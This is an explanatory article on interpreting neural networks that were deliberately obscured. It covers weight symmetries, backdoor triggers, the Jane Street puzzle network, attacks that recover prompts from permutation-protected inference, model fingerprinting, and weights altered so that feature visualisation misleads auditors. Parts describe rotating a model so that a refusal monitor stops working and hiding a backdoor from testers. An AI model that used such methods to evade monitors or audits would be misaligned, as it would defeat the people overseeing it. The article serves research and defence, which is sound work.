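# Interpretability of deliberately obscured neural networks

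## What is hidden when a network is obscured

A neural network is a computer program made up mostly of numbers, called weights. Its developers choose how the calculations are arranged (the architecture), and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so anyone who wants to learn how it reaches its answers has to work backwards from the weights. The research field that attempts this is called interpretability.

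An obscured network is one whose weights, structure or behaviour someone has deliberately made hard to see or understand. A company may want to stop competitors from copying a model that cost a great deal to train. A clinic may want an outside firm's model to process its scans without letting the firm see them. An attacker may want to pass on a model with a fault that only the attacker can trigger. Programmers have long obscured ordinary software too. In *Protecting Software through Obfuscation*, Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues (2016) trace the practice back to the early days of programming, when programmers hid messages for users to stumble on, and name malware and the protection of commercial products as its main uses since.

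### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 turns the inputs 3 and 2 into the sum 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and outputs 3. With the inputs 0 and 2, the sum is 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 and the output is 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. One complete calculation from input to final output is called a forward pass.

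Weights and activations give an investigator different evidence. The weights are stored in the model's file and stay the same for every input, while activations exist only when the network runs and change with each input.

Most language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in detail in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token embedding. Each embedding then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer, a small network of ordinary units that works on one token at a time.

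An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *i*, it scores every token *j* up to and including that position by

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and averages the value vectors according to those shares. A final matrix brings the result back to the length of the original vector. In a sentence about a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was too tired, a head can in this way carry information about the chicken into the vector for "it".

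Attention heads and feedforward layers add their results to the token's vector without overwriting what is already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into output logits, which score every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. An investigator can also apply the unembedding at earlier stages. Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, does this with a 12-layer model and lets the reader see the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of 13 stages.

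### What counts as understanding a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies these internal calculations. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Under the paper's definition, a person understands how a network makes its decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

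Researchers are far from fully understanding even networks that nobody has obscured. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so studying a network unit by unit yields poor explanations. A popular alternative, sparse dictionary learning, trains a second, small network to re-express the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with 16 million patterns and replaced the real activations with the re-expressed ones, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Experts can therefore understand a network only in part before anyone obscures it, and their failure to understand a model is not evidence that someone tampered with it.

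### Four things a person can hide

Obscuring a network hides the coordinates in which its weights are written. If someone swaps two units in a layer, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. Every output stays the same, but the weights no longer match the original file number by number. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can also rotate a transformer's residual stream, by rotating every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Changes of this kind are function-preserving, and those that an architecture always allows are its weight symmetries. Function-preserving changes to software are often protective. For example, vendors give different users differently written copies of the same program so that an attack on one copy is less likely to work on the rest. Someone who has copied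 another person's model could make such changes to hide where it came from.

An obscured network can hide the program it runs. A person designs such a network, without training, to carry out a procedure that the designer knows but someone studying the network does not. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes one such compiled network, which the trading firm published as a puzzle. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost everything anyone types. It has about 2,500 layers of hand-set weights. Jane Street wanted to set an enjoyable problem and attract people who could solve it. In commercial software, companies more often hide a program's workings because they regard the algorithm as a trade secret.

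Locks and encryption restrict outsiders' access to the weights, the data or both. Many phone apps contain a neural network, and their makers scramble the model file so that a competitor who unpacks the app cannot easily copy the model. A clinic may instead use encrypted inference to protect patients' scans from whoever runs the model. These restrictions also determine what an investigator can study. An investigator who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access, while one who also has the weights and activations has white-box access. Many puzzles for machine-learning enthusiasts give only black-box access, but Jane Street deliberately gave solvers the whole network.

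A network can hide rare behaviour. For example, a model might read road signs correctly in every test but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. The motive for hiding one is usually malicious. The model's file can look normal and access to it can be unrestricted, but testers miss the fault because they have no reason to try yellow stickers.

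One model can combine several of these. Jane Street's puzzle network, for example, is an unfamiliar program with a trigger, a particular phrase that makes it output something other than 0.

### Reading the weights and running the network

An investigator can study any of these networks in two ways. Static analysis means examining the weights and structure without running the network. Runtime analysis, which security researchers usually call "dynamic analysis", means running the network and recording its outputs, its internal activations, or hardware traces of the computation, such as timing.

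Software engineers have long compared the strengths of static and dynamic analysis. Ernst explains in *Static and dynamic analysis* that a sound static analysis produces statements that hold for every possible input, but that these statements are often weaker than the full truth. For example, it might establish that a function never returns a negative number, when the function in fact returns the absolute value of its input. Running the program gives exact facts about the observed runs, with no guarantee about the others. Testing can therefore reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none.

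The same trade-off applies to networks, but static analysis is weaker there. A programmer can usually tell what an instruction in a conventional program does, whereas an investigator cannot tell what a weight of 0.37 is for, even with every other weight available. Static analysis therefore covers the whole network without explaining what it does. Runtime analysis shows how the network behaves, but only on the inputs that somebody chose. The road-sign model would appear to work correctly on a million photographs if none of them included a yellow sticker.

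Running the model can be very effective against locks. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied models inside Android apps whose makers had hidden the weights and replaced the names of the operations with random strings. The model file alone reveals little, but the app has to restore the correct weights to compute a correct answer, so the researchers built a tool that records them at that moment. The tool recovered 98.76% of the weights according to the paper's abstract, and 100% according to its introduction. At either rate, the protection failed against anyone able to run the app and observe it. The result applies to schemes that restore the true weights during a run, and the researchers then proposed one that does not.

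For conventional software, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that simple static tools have trouble with even basic obfuscation, while a human analyst who can switch between static and runtime methods defeats many of the stronger forms. They also found that how well obfuscation works depends heavily on the analyst's goal. Extracting a piece of code is less demanding than understanding it. For example, people who broke the copy protection on digital media sometimes copied the decryption routine from a licensed player into a counterfeit one without working out how it functioned. Similarly, a competitor who recovers all the weights from a phone app can run and sell the model, but knows no more about how it works than about any other network.

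### Five degrees of recovery

"Recovering" what someone has hidden in a network can thus mean several things, and it helps to keep five of them apart:

1. telling that a model is altered;
2. locating the alteration;
3. describing what the alteration does;
4. finding the trigger that sets it off;
5. predicting how the model will behave on new inputs.

Identification means telling that a model is altered, or which of several models is, and description means saying what the alteration does. In the Jane Street puzzle, a university student named Alex reached the five one at a time and got stuck in between, which shows how separate the five can be. The puzzle's network was built by hand, so "altered" here means that it was not produced by training.

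He needed only minutes to recognize that someone had designed the network by hand. He plotted the weights of the last layer and saw that they were all whole numbers, which training would not produce. He did not yet know what the network was for.

He then located the part that decides the output. The last two layers compare a 16-byte number *v*, which the rest of the network computes from the text, with a fixed number *x* that anyone can work out from the biases. For each byte they calculate

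ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

which equals 1 when the two bytes match and 0 for any other whole numbers. The final unit adds the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all sixteen bytes match. This explained why the network almost always outputs 0. It left open how a piece of text becomes the number *v*, and that was the job of all the other layers.

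Alex spent days describing those layers. He merged units that only passed a value along, which reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He worked out the largest value each unit could reach, which is a static analysis in Ernst's sense because such limits hold for every input. He then gave the problem to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 but got no further. He finally made progress by guessing that the designer, wanting a good puzzle, had chosen a function that nobody can run backwards. The standard examples are hash functions, which turn any text into a number of fixed length. The widths of the layers repeated in 32 identical stretches, which fitted the guess. Alex entered texts into the network, computed several common hashes of them separately, and compared the results with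 the activations in the second-to-last layer. Only the hash function MD5 matched.

Alex now knew what the network computed and which hash value would activate it, but he still did not have the trigger. MD5 is designed to make it hard to recover an input from its hash. He tried combinations from a list of the 10,000 most popular English words and found nothing. He eventually found the trigger using a longer list, but only because the designer had chosen two lower-case English words separated by a space. If the designer had chosen a long random phrase, Alex would have had a complete description of the mechanism but no realistic way to find the trigger.

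Prediction failed for texts longer than 32 characters, where the network's internal number no longer matched MD5. Alex traced the fault to the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text in bits and should spread that length over four bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, which the correct procedure stores as 128, 1, 0, 0. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex suspected a deliberate weakness and spent two days on it, until Jane Street told him that the bug was an accident. The people who built the network had its full design, but their description of it still gave wrong predictions for these longer texts.

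The degrees do not have to come in this order either. If a friend had told Alex the two words on the first evening, he would have known the trigger, but not that the network contains MD5 or whether other texts also set it off. Other texts almost certainly do, because the network accepts up to 55 characters and there are vastly more texts of that length than there are MD5 values.

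## Different weights, same function

Reordering the units in a layer is the simplest weight symmetry. A network with one input, one layer of *n* ReLU units and one output computes

*y* = *a*₁ ReLU(*w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *a*₂ ReLU(*w*₂*x* + *b*₂) + … + *a*ₙ ReLU(*w*ₙ*x* + *b*ₙ)

Each *w* is a unit's incoming weight, *b* is its bias, and *a* is the outgoing weight that multiplies its activation. Reordering the units only reorders the terms of this sum, so all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of ten units give the same function.

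ReLU units also allow rescaling. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number *s* multiplies its output by *s*, so dividing the outgoing weight by *s* restores the original result:

*a* ReLU(*wx* + *b*) = (*a*/*s*) ReLU(*swx* + *sb*), for any *s* > 0

The scaling factor has to be positive because ReLU(3) is 3 while ReLU(−3) is 0, not −3. Rescaling also works only for some types of unit. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses a smoothed version of ReLU called GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Doubling the input changes that share too, so the output does not double. Rescaling GPT-2's units therefore changes what the network computes, although reordering them does not.

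The following two small networks compute the same function:

*y* = 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

*y* = 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) − 0.1·ReLU(10*x* + 10)

The bottom network is the top one with its units rescaled. The first unit's incoming weight and bias are divided by 3, and its outgoing weight is multiplied by 3. The other unit's incoming weight and bias are multiplied by 10, and its outgoing weight is divided by 10. The two networks give the same output at every *x*, although all six weights and biases differ. At *x* = 3, for example, the top network gives 2·3 − 4 = 2 and the bottom one gives 6·1 − 0.1·40 = 2.

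Attention heads allow even more freedom. If a token's vector is the row *x*ᵢ, its query is *x*ᵢ*W*_Q and the key of another token is *x*ⱼ*W*_K. The score between them, before the division by √*d*, is

*x*ᵢ *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *x*ⱼᵀ

The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product. For any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *C*, replacing *W*_Q by *W*_Q*C* and *W*_K by *W*_K(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score unchanged, because the new product is *W*_Q*CC*⁻¹*W*_Kᵀ and *CC*⁻¹ cancels. A similar replacement works for the value matrix and the head's final matrix. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, and in those models *C* has to be compatible with the rotations. Whole heads can also be reordered within a layer, because the layer adds up their results.

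Two networks can give the same output for every input even when none of these changes can turn one into the other. For example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) equals *x*, and so does ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(−*x* − 1) − 1. The units in the first expression switch on or off at *x* = 0 and those in the second at *x* = −1, and neither reordering nor rescaling the units can move that point. This is one reason a network can have more than one explanation even when nobody has disguised it.

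### Findings that survive a rewrite

At *x* = 3, the two units of the worked example have activations 3 and 4 in the top version but 1 and 40 in the bottom one. An investigator who ranked units by the size of their activations would see two nearly equal units in the top version and a very unequal pair in the bottom one. Multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives the same contributions to the output in both versions, 6 and −4. The units also switch on at the same points in both, *x* = 2 and *x* = −1.

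The same reasoning sorts the usual results of interpretability research:

| Finding | After a function-preserving rewrite |
|---|---|
| Output for a given input | Unchanged |
| Effect of removing a whole attention head | Unchanged, though the head may have a new number |
| Which tokens a head attends to | Unchanged |
| Product of a head's query and key matrices | Unchanged by a new basis inside the head; reordering the residual stream reorders its rows and columns |
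| A unit's contribution to the next layer | Unchanged, apart from any reordering of that layer |
| A unit's number | Meaningless after reordering |
| Size of a unit's activation | Meaningless after rescaling |
| A direction, written as a list of coordinates | Wrong after a change of basis |

The last three rows matter most to people who bring findings from elsewhere, such as a published list of important units, and much less to someone who studies the rewritten network from scratch. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined five chat models whose refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in the residual stream. They looked for this direction by comparing each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. If someone rotated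 the residual stream of such a model, a monitor that read the old coordinates would no longer track refusals, but repeating the comparison on the rotated model would find the direction again.

### GPT-2 with a secret vocabulary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tried to measure how much harder it is to interpret a network after obfuscation. They used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

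GPT-2 small was a convenient choice because *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already mapped how it completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the attention heads involved and their roles. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer later heads away from the repeated name, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the "name movers") copy the remaining name to the output, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the model's score for the right answer.

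Every token in GPT-2's vocabulary has an ID number. Florencio and Barton shuffled these numbers once, at random, and treated the mapping as secret. They trained a network with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on about 10 billion tokens of educational text, using the shuffled numbers. They compared it with the standard GPT-2 small on eight prompts that put pairs of names into sentences like the one about John and Mary.

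They began with logit attribution. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the difference between two logits:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = *x* · (*u*_Mary − *u*_John)

Here *x* is the final residual-stream vector and each *u* is the column of the unembedding matrix for that name. Since *x* is the sum of what every head and feedforward layer added, the difference splits into one contribution from each. Layer 9 contributed most to the right answer, mainly through heads 9.6 and 9.9. Layers 10 and 11 worked against it, mainly through heads 10.7 and 11.10. Florencio and Barton report that the same heads dominated in the disguised model and that they saw no difference between the models at the level of heads and layers, only in the activations of individual units.

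Florencio and Barton then used activation patching, which involves running the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that leads to the wrong answer, copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measuring how far the output moves back toward the right answer. In the standard model, the information that decides the answer sat at the second mention of the subject's name in the early layers and moved to the last token between layers 6 and 8. After that, the residual stream changed little. In the disguised model, the information followed the same route but spread over more tokens and layers, and layers 9 to 11 kept altering the residual stream. When they patched the attention and feedforward layers separately, attention accounted for most of the effect in both models, and the only feedforward layer that mattered was the first. Patching single heads showed that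 heads 9.6 and 9.9 no longer had a clear positive effect in the disguised model, and that more of the late heads had negative effects.

They concluded that the disguise leaves the overall circuit in place but forces the model to do extra work in its later layers.

### Problems with the comparison

The disguise cannot have caused that extra work. If one copy of an untrained network trains on ordinary text and another, with its embedding rows rearranged to match the secret numbering, trains on the relabelled version of that text, the two perform the same calculations at every step, apart from rounding. The embedding lookup undoes the relabelling before the first layer, so layers 9 to 11 have none of it to decode. Because the rows of GPT-2's embedding table start as random numbers from a single distribution, training on shuffled token numbers amounts to training an ordinary model from a different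 random start.

The study was meant to help explain schemes that scramble hidden states, and its introduction promises tests of both permutations and linear transforms. But the experiment permutes only the token numbers and leaves the hidden states unchanged. It also provides weaker secrecy than the schemes that inspired it. Its renumbering is fixed, so the new numbers for common words still appear often, as in a substitution cipher, whereas *PermLLM*, the scheme that Florencio and Barton adapted, draws a new shuffle for every forward pass.

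So the differences in patching need another explanation, and several differences in training could provide one. OpenAI trained the standard model on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Florencio and Barton used a different dataset, their own training schedule and a different random start. The obvious control is an undisguised model trained on the same text and schedule, ideally from several random starts, but Florencio and Barton don't describe training one.

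A different random seed alone can change how GPT-2 solves this task. He and colleagues examined OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. Each of the six solved between 98.9 and 99.8% of the prompts. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a prompt that called for the other name, and looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer to that name in more than 90% of cases. This set contained three heads in OpenAI's model and two in each of the other five.

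Eight prompts are also very few for detecting a spread-out signal. He et al. checked how often a researcher using a limited number of prompts would conclude that some small set of heads passes a threshold when the best set falls half a percentage point short. This happened 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Florencio and Barton measured something else, but they averaged over eight prompts and gave no error estimates.

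The attribution results, by contrast, match too well. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two separately trained models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched each head with the head in the same layer of another model that attended to text most similarly. In models with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the middle. A head can therefore lack a close counterpart anywhere in the same layer of another model, let alone at the same number.

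Florencio and Barton nevertheless found the four published numbers, 9.6, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10, in both models. Even if the disguised model did develop two helpful heads in layer 9 and one harmful head in each of layers 10 and 11, random numbering would put all four in the published slots with probability 1/66 × 1/12 × 1/12, or about one in 9,500. Someone may have run the attribution on the standard weights twice, or started training from OpenAI's weights by mistake. The paper does not rule out either. Its captions identify the model for each patching plot but not for the attribution plots. The patching results also fit poorly with the match, since heads that write the answer directly to the output in both models should matter in both when patched.

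The abstract claims more than the experiments support. It says that logit attributions became "too noisy to reconstruct", but the results section describes attribution patterns that look the same in both models. It says that the disguise makes users' prompts harder to recover, but the researchers report no attempt to recover one. It also says that the model kept its top-level performance, but they give no final score for the disguised model. They used the standard GPT-2 small's score of 0.2955 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 0.25, to decide when to stop training.

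The experiment still provides modest evidence that patching can find a familiar circuit in a second GPT-2-style model. For an exact rewrite of a trained network, algebra gives a firmer answer than the experiment could, because it shows that patching whole heads must produce the same numbers as before.

Researchers need a comparison that ignores numbering and coordinates to tell whether two separately trained models work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble its parent's more than the other model's, allowing for any linear conversion between them. The score is near 1 when the comparison cannot tell the two sets of variants apart and 0 when it always can. On a toy problem with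 hand-written networks, four sorting-based methods scored 0.43 on average with one another and 0.01 with two counting-based methods. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Earlier studies had found by hand that the two families use different circuits.

### Prompts recovered from shuffled states

Several privacy schemes use weight symmetries as protection. In one called STIP, a model's developer reorders the weights and gives them to a company that runs the model. The user reorders the coordinates of the prompt's embeddings to match, and the company computes the right answer without seeing the original weights or embeddings.

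A large number of possible shuffles does not by itself make such schemes secure, because an attacker does not have to find the shuffle. Their designers nevertheless cite this number as protection. *PermLLM* (2024) correctly counts more than 32! arrangements of the attention scores and calls the chance of guessing the right one negligible. *CENTAUR* (2024) correctly notes that a vector with 768 coordinates has 768! orderings, far too many for any computer to try.

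*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) starts with unshuffled hidden states. A GPT-style model reads from left to right, so the first hidden state depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on every token in the vocabulary, keeps the one whose hidden state matches, and then does the same for each later token. Recovering a prompt of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* therefore takes at most about *V* × *N* trials, compared with up to *V*ᴺ for a blind search. By trying likely tokens first, the researchers cut the average to about 100 trials per token and decoded a 50-token prompt in around two minutes. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues also presented the basic technique in a peer-reviewed paper, *Hidden No More* (2025).

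If the scheme shuffles the coordinates of each hidden state, the attacker only has to sort the numbers in both vectors before comparing them. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each guess with all the remaining states. Only one of them can depend on the first token alone, only one on the first two, and so on. With both shuffles in place, Thomas and colleagues recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of 1,000 prompts word for word, depending on the layer and on whether they attacked Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.1.

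The method works because different prompts almost never produce the same set of numbers, even after sorting. The attacker also needs weights they can run. STIP gives the company the reordered weights but withholds the embedding table, which helps little because many models reuse that table as their unembedding matrix, and the company has the unembedding matrix. *PermLLM* has a better defence because it reveals the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the model's provider. The attack then threatens privacy only if someone else obtains those values.

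Adding more secrets does not necessarily help. When a language model generates text, it stores vectors for earlier tokens in a cache to avoid computing them again. KV-Cloak protects each block of this cache with secret rotations, a secret marker added to one row, and a fresh shuffle of the rows. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, defeated it by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token. This makes all the rows identical before the marker is added, so shuffling only moves the marker. The roughly 21 trillion orderings of a 16-row block therefore produce only 16 distinguishable results. The differences between these results reveal the secret marker and rotations, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's requests.

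In a test with 3,000 real user prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the protected blocks, but had to estimate the order of the tokens separately with a language model. The attacker must be able to read the cache and submit prompts, and the system must use the same secrets for the attacker and the victim. Changing the secrets between requests prevents the attacker from reusing the solution. With other shuffles too, protection depends on how many different results the attacker can see, and a well-chosen input can make that number very small. Shuffling can also fail to protect weights. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, show that *d* + 1 queries to a shuffled linear layer with *d* inputs are enough to recover exactly a summary that does not depend on the order of its outputs.

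### Undoing a change of coordinates

An investigator who has both the original model and a suspected copy can try to align them, by matching units or directions in one to those in the other, before comparing their weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), an overview of methods for tracing models, describes AWM, which aligns the embeddings and the query and key matrices before measuring their similarity. Its developers report that it can still tell related from unrelated models after extensive further training. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another method, MDIR, which reconstructs the correspondence between two sets of weights and estimates how likely such a close match would be by chance. This estimate matters in a dispute over copying because a similarity score means little without knowing how similar unrelated models are.

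A canonical form makes it possible to work on each network separately. The investigator rewrites the network according to a fixed rule, so that all its equivalent versions end up the same. In the worked example, the rule could be to scale every incoming weight to 1 and list the units by the point where they switch on, from right to left. Both versions then become

*y* = 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

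The singular value decomposition also gives attention heads a canonical form. It factors the product *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ as *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* have perpendicular columns of length one and *S* is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers in descending order, called singular values. Florencio and Barton use it to define new query and key matrices *U*√*S* and *V*√*S*. Any two heads with the same product get the same pair, except that matching columns can have their signs flipped and columns with equal singular values can differ. Further training shifts the weights slightly and can reorder singular values that are close together, so canonical forms work best for exact rewrites.

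Many methods for tracing a model's origin compute a fingerprint from the weights without rewriting them first. A fingerprint is a set of numbers that stay the same under a change of coordinates. For example, if someone reorders the residual stream with a permutation matrix *P*, the product *M* = *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ becomes *P*ᵀ*MP*. This reorders the entries of *M* but doesn't change its singular values or its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves). *SELF* (2025) builds its fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues of this kind, taken from several attention layers. HuRef and GhostSpec also use quantities that stay the same under such changes of coordinates.

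These fingerprints come from static analysis and provably survive exact changes of coordinates. The evidence that they survive retraining is empirical and comes mostly from tests by the methods' own developers. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* describes fingerprints from weights as typically weak when someone merges several models or trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. A match is also not proof, because two different matrices can share all their singular values.

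Someone can also reuse a model's weights in a different architecture. Solar-10.7B's developers, for example, openly acknowledge that they built it from Mistral-7B, extending the original 32 layers to 48. It is unclear how a method that pairs layers one by one would compare the two. *FNF* (2026) reports that its fingerprint identified their common origin, while CKA, a standard measure of how similar two models' activations are, did not. The fingerprint also identified shared origins in tests where the researchers had reordered and then rescaled the models' weights.

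Earlier fingerprints based on weights can break when someone transforms the model, and earlier ones based on activations can give high similarity scores to unrelated models. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by running the model and recording how its representations change from layer to layer, using measures that do not depend on the order of the units. They report that the method withstands reordering, fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights), merging and deliberate attempts to defeat it, and that the fingerprint is smaller than 0.3 mebibytes.

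A fingerprint identifies where a model came from but doesn't describe what it does. It can save an investigator a great deal of work if the original is a well-studied public model. For example, someone who traced a disguised network to GPT-2 small could align the two and find the new index numbers of the name-mover heads. The published findings would then apply to the disguised network, except to anything the person who copied the model had since trained it to do.

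## Models whose internals mislead explanation methods

An exact rewrite of a network has to preserve its output for every input. Someone who only wants a network to pass inspection has more freedom, because it has to behave normally just on the inputs an inspector is likely to try. Everything else about the network can change, including the results the inspector gets from interpretability tools.

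An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation. Jane Street's puzzle network compares a hash of the text with a stored number, so it is unfaithful to say that the network looks up two particular words, even though that explanation predicts the right output for nearly every text anyone would type. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all others. Someone who had seen only the network's outputs could not have identified the hash function.

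If a method explains two models differently even though they give the same outputs on all the inputs that matter, its explanations must depend on something other than those outputs. This can be appropriate. For example, Sun and Toneva's sorting-based and counting-based networks solve the same problem in different ways, so faithful explanations of them should differ.

An explanation can mislead when it depends on something that plays no part in how the model handles ordinary inputs, such as the model's response to images that no camera would produce. Tests on ordinary inputs do not constrain that response, so whoever sets the weights may be able to choose it and thereby control the explanation. The opposite failure, in which two models behave differently but receive the same explanation, is just as serious because an inspector cannot use the explanation to tell which model they have.

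### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered an image classifier called Inception-V1 so that every unit in its last layer produced a misleading picture. They could make a unit's picture show another unit's class or the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made all 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same picture, although the units still did different jobs and the classifier's accuracy did not change.

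These manipulations require access to a model's weights, which its supplier has. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against relying on feature visualisation when a regulator or other outside party audits a model.

They also found a problem in unaltered networks. They fed the pictures for each class back into the ordinary Inception-V1 and compared the activations with those from photographs of the same class. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 is the level between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 in about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So in most of the network, a "cat" picture resembled cat photographs no more than it resembled photographs of airplanes or pizza.

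Better pictures would not solve this, because a unit's strongest response is a poor guide to its other responses. Suppose a unit has a single input between 0 and 1, and its activation rises from a minimum of 0 at input 0 to a maximum of 1 at input 1. The activation might stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then rise sharply, or it might rise almost to 1 by an input of 0.01 and stay there. Feature visualisation gives the same result for both. If we guess that the activation at input 0.5 is 0.5, we are wrong by about half the range in either case, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

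Geirhos and colleagues prove that if all we know about a function is that it is a neural network, seeing the exact inputs that produce its highest and lowest activations doesn't let us guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than the midpoint between those activations. Knowing that the function always rises with its inputs does not help either. Among the types of function they studied, exact prediction was guaranteed only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. These are worst-case results, so a typical trained unit may be more predictable, but an auditor who suspects that someone chose the weights deliberately has less reason to count on that.

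### Scores for the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. A bank might use it to see how much an applicant's income affected a loan model's decision. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, which can be a set of other applicants or a single reference point such as an all-black image.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. A method is complete if the scores φ for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

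φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

It is linear if, whenever the model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

A loan model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that income is measured in tens of thousands, the applicant's income is 5, the baseline is 0, and the output is the probability of approval. Two models give these outputs, with straight lines in between:

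| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at *f*(5) − *f*(0), which is 0.3 for both models. But a slightly higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. If model A instead gave 0.8 at an income of 0, its score would be −0.3, even though its outputs for incomes between 4 and 6 would be the same.

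Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the input. Their proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but purely linear models do not. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the score can do no better in the worst case than guess at random between two accounts of the model's behaviour near the input.

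The SHAP score of 0.3 correctly describes how the applicant compares with the baseline. It becomes misleading when the bank uses it to advise the applicant on what to change.

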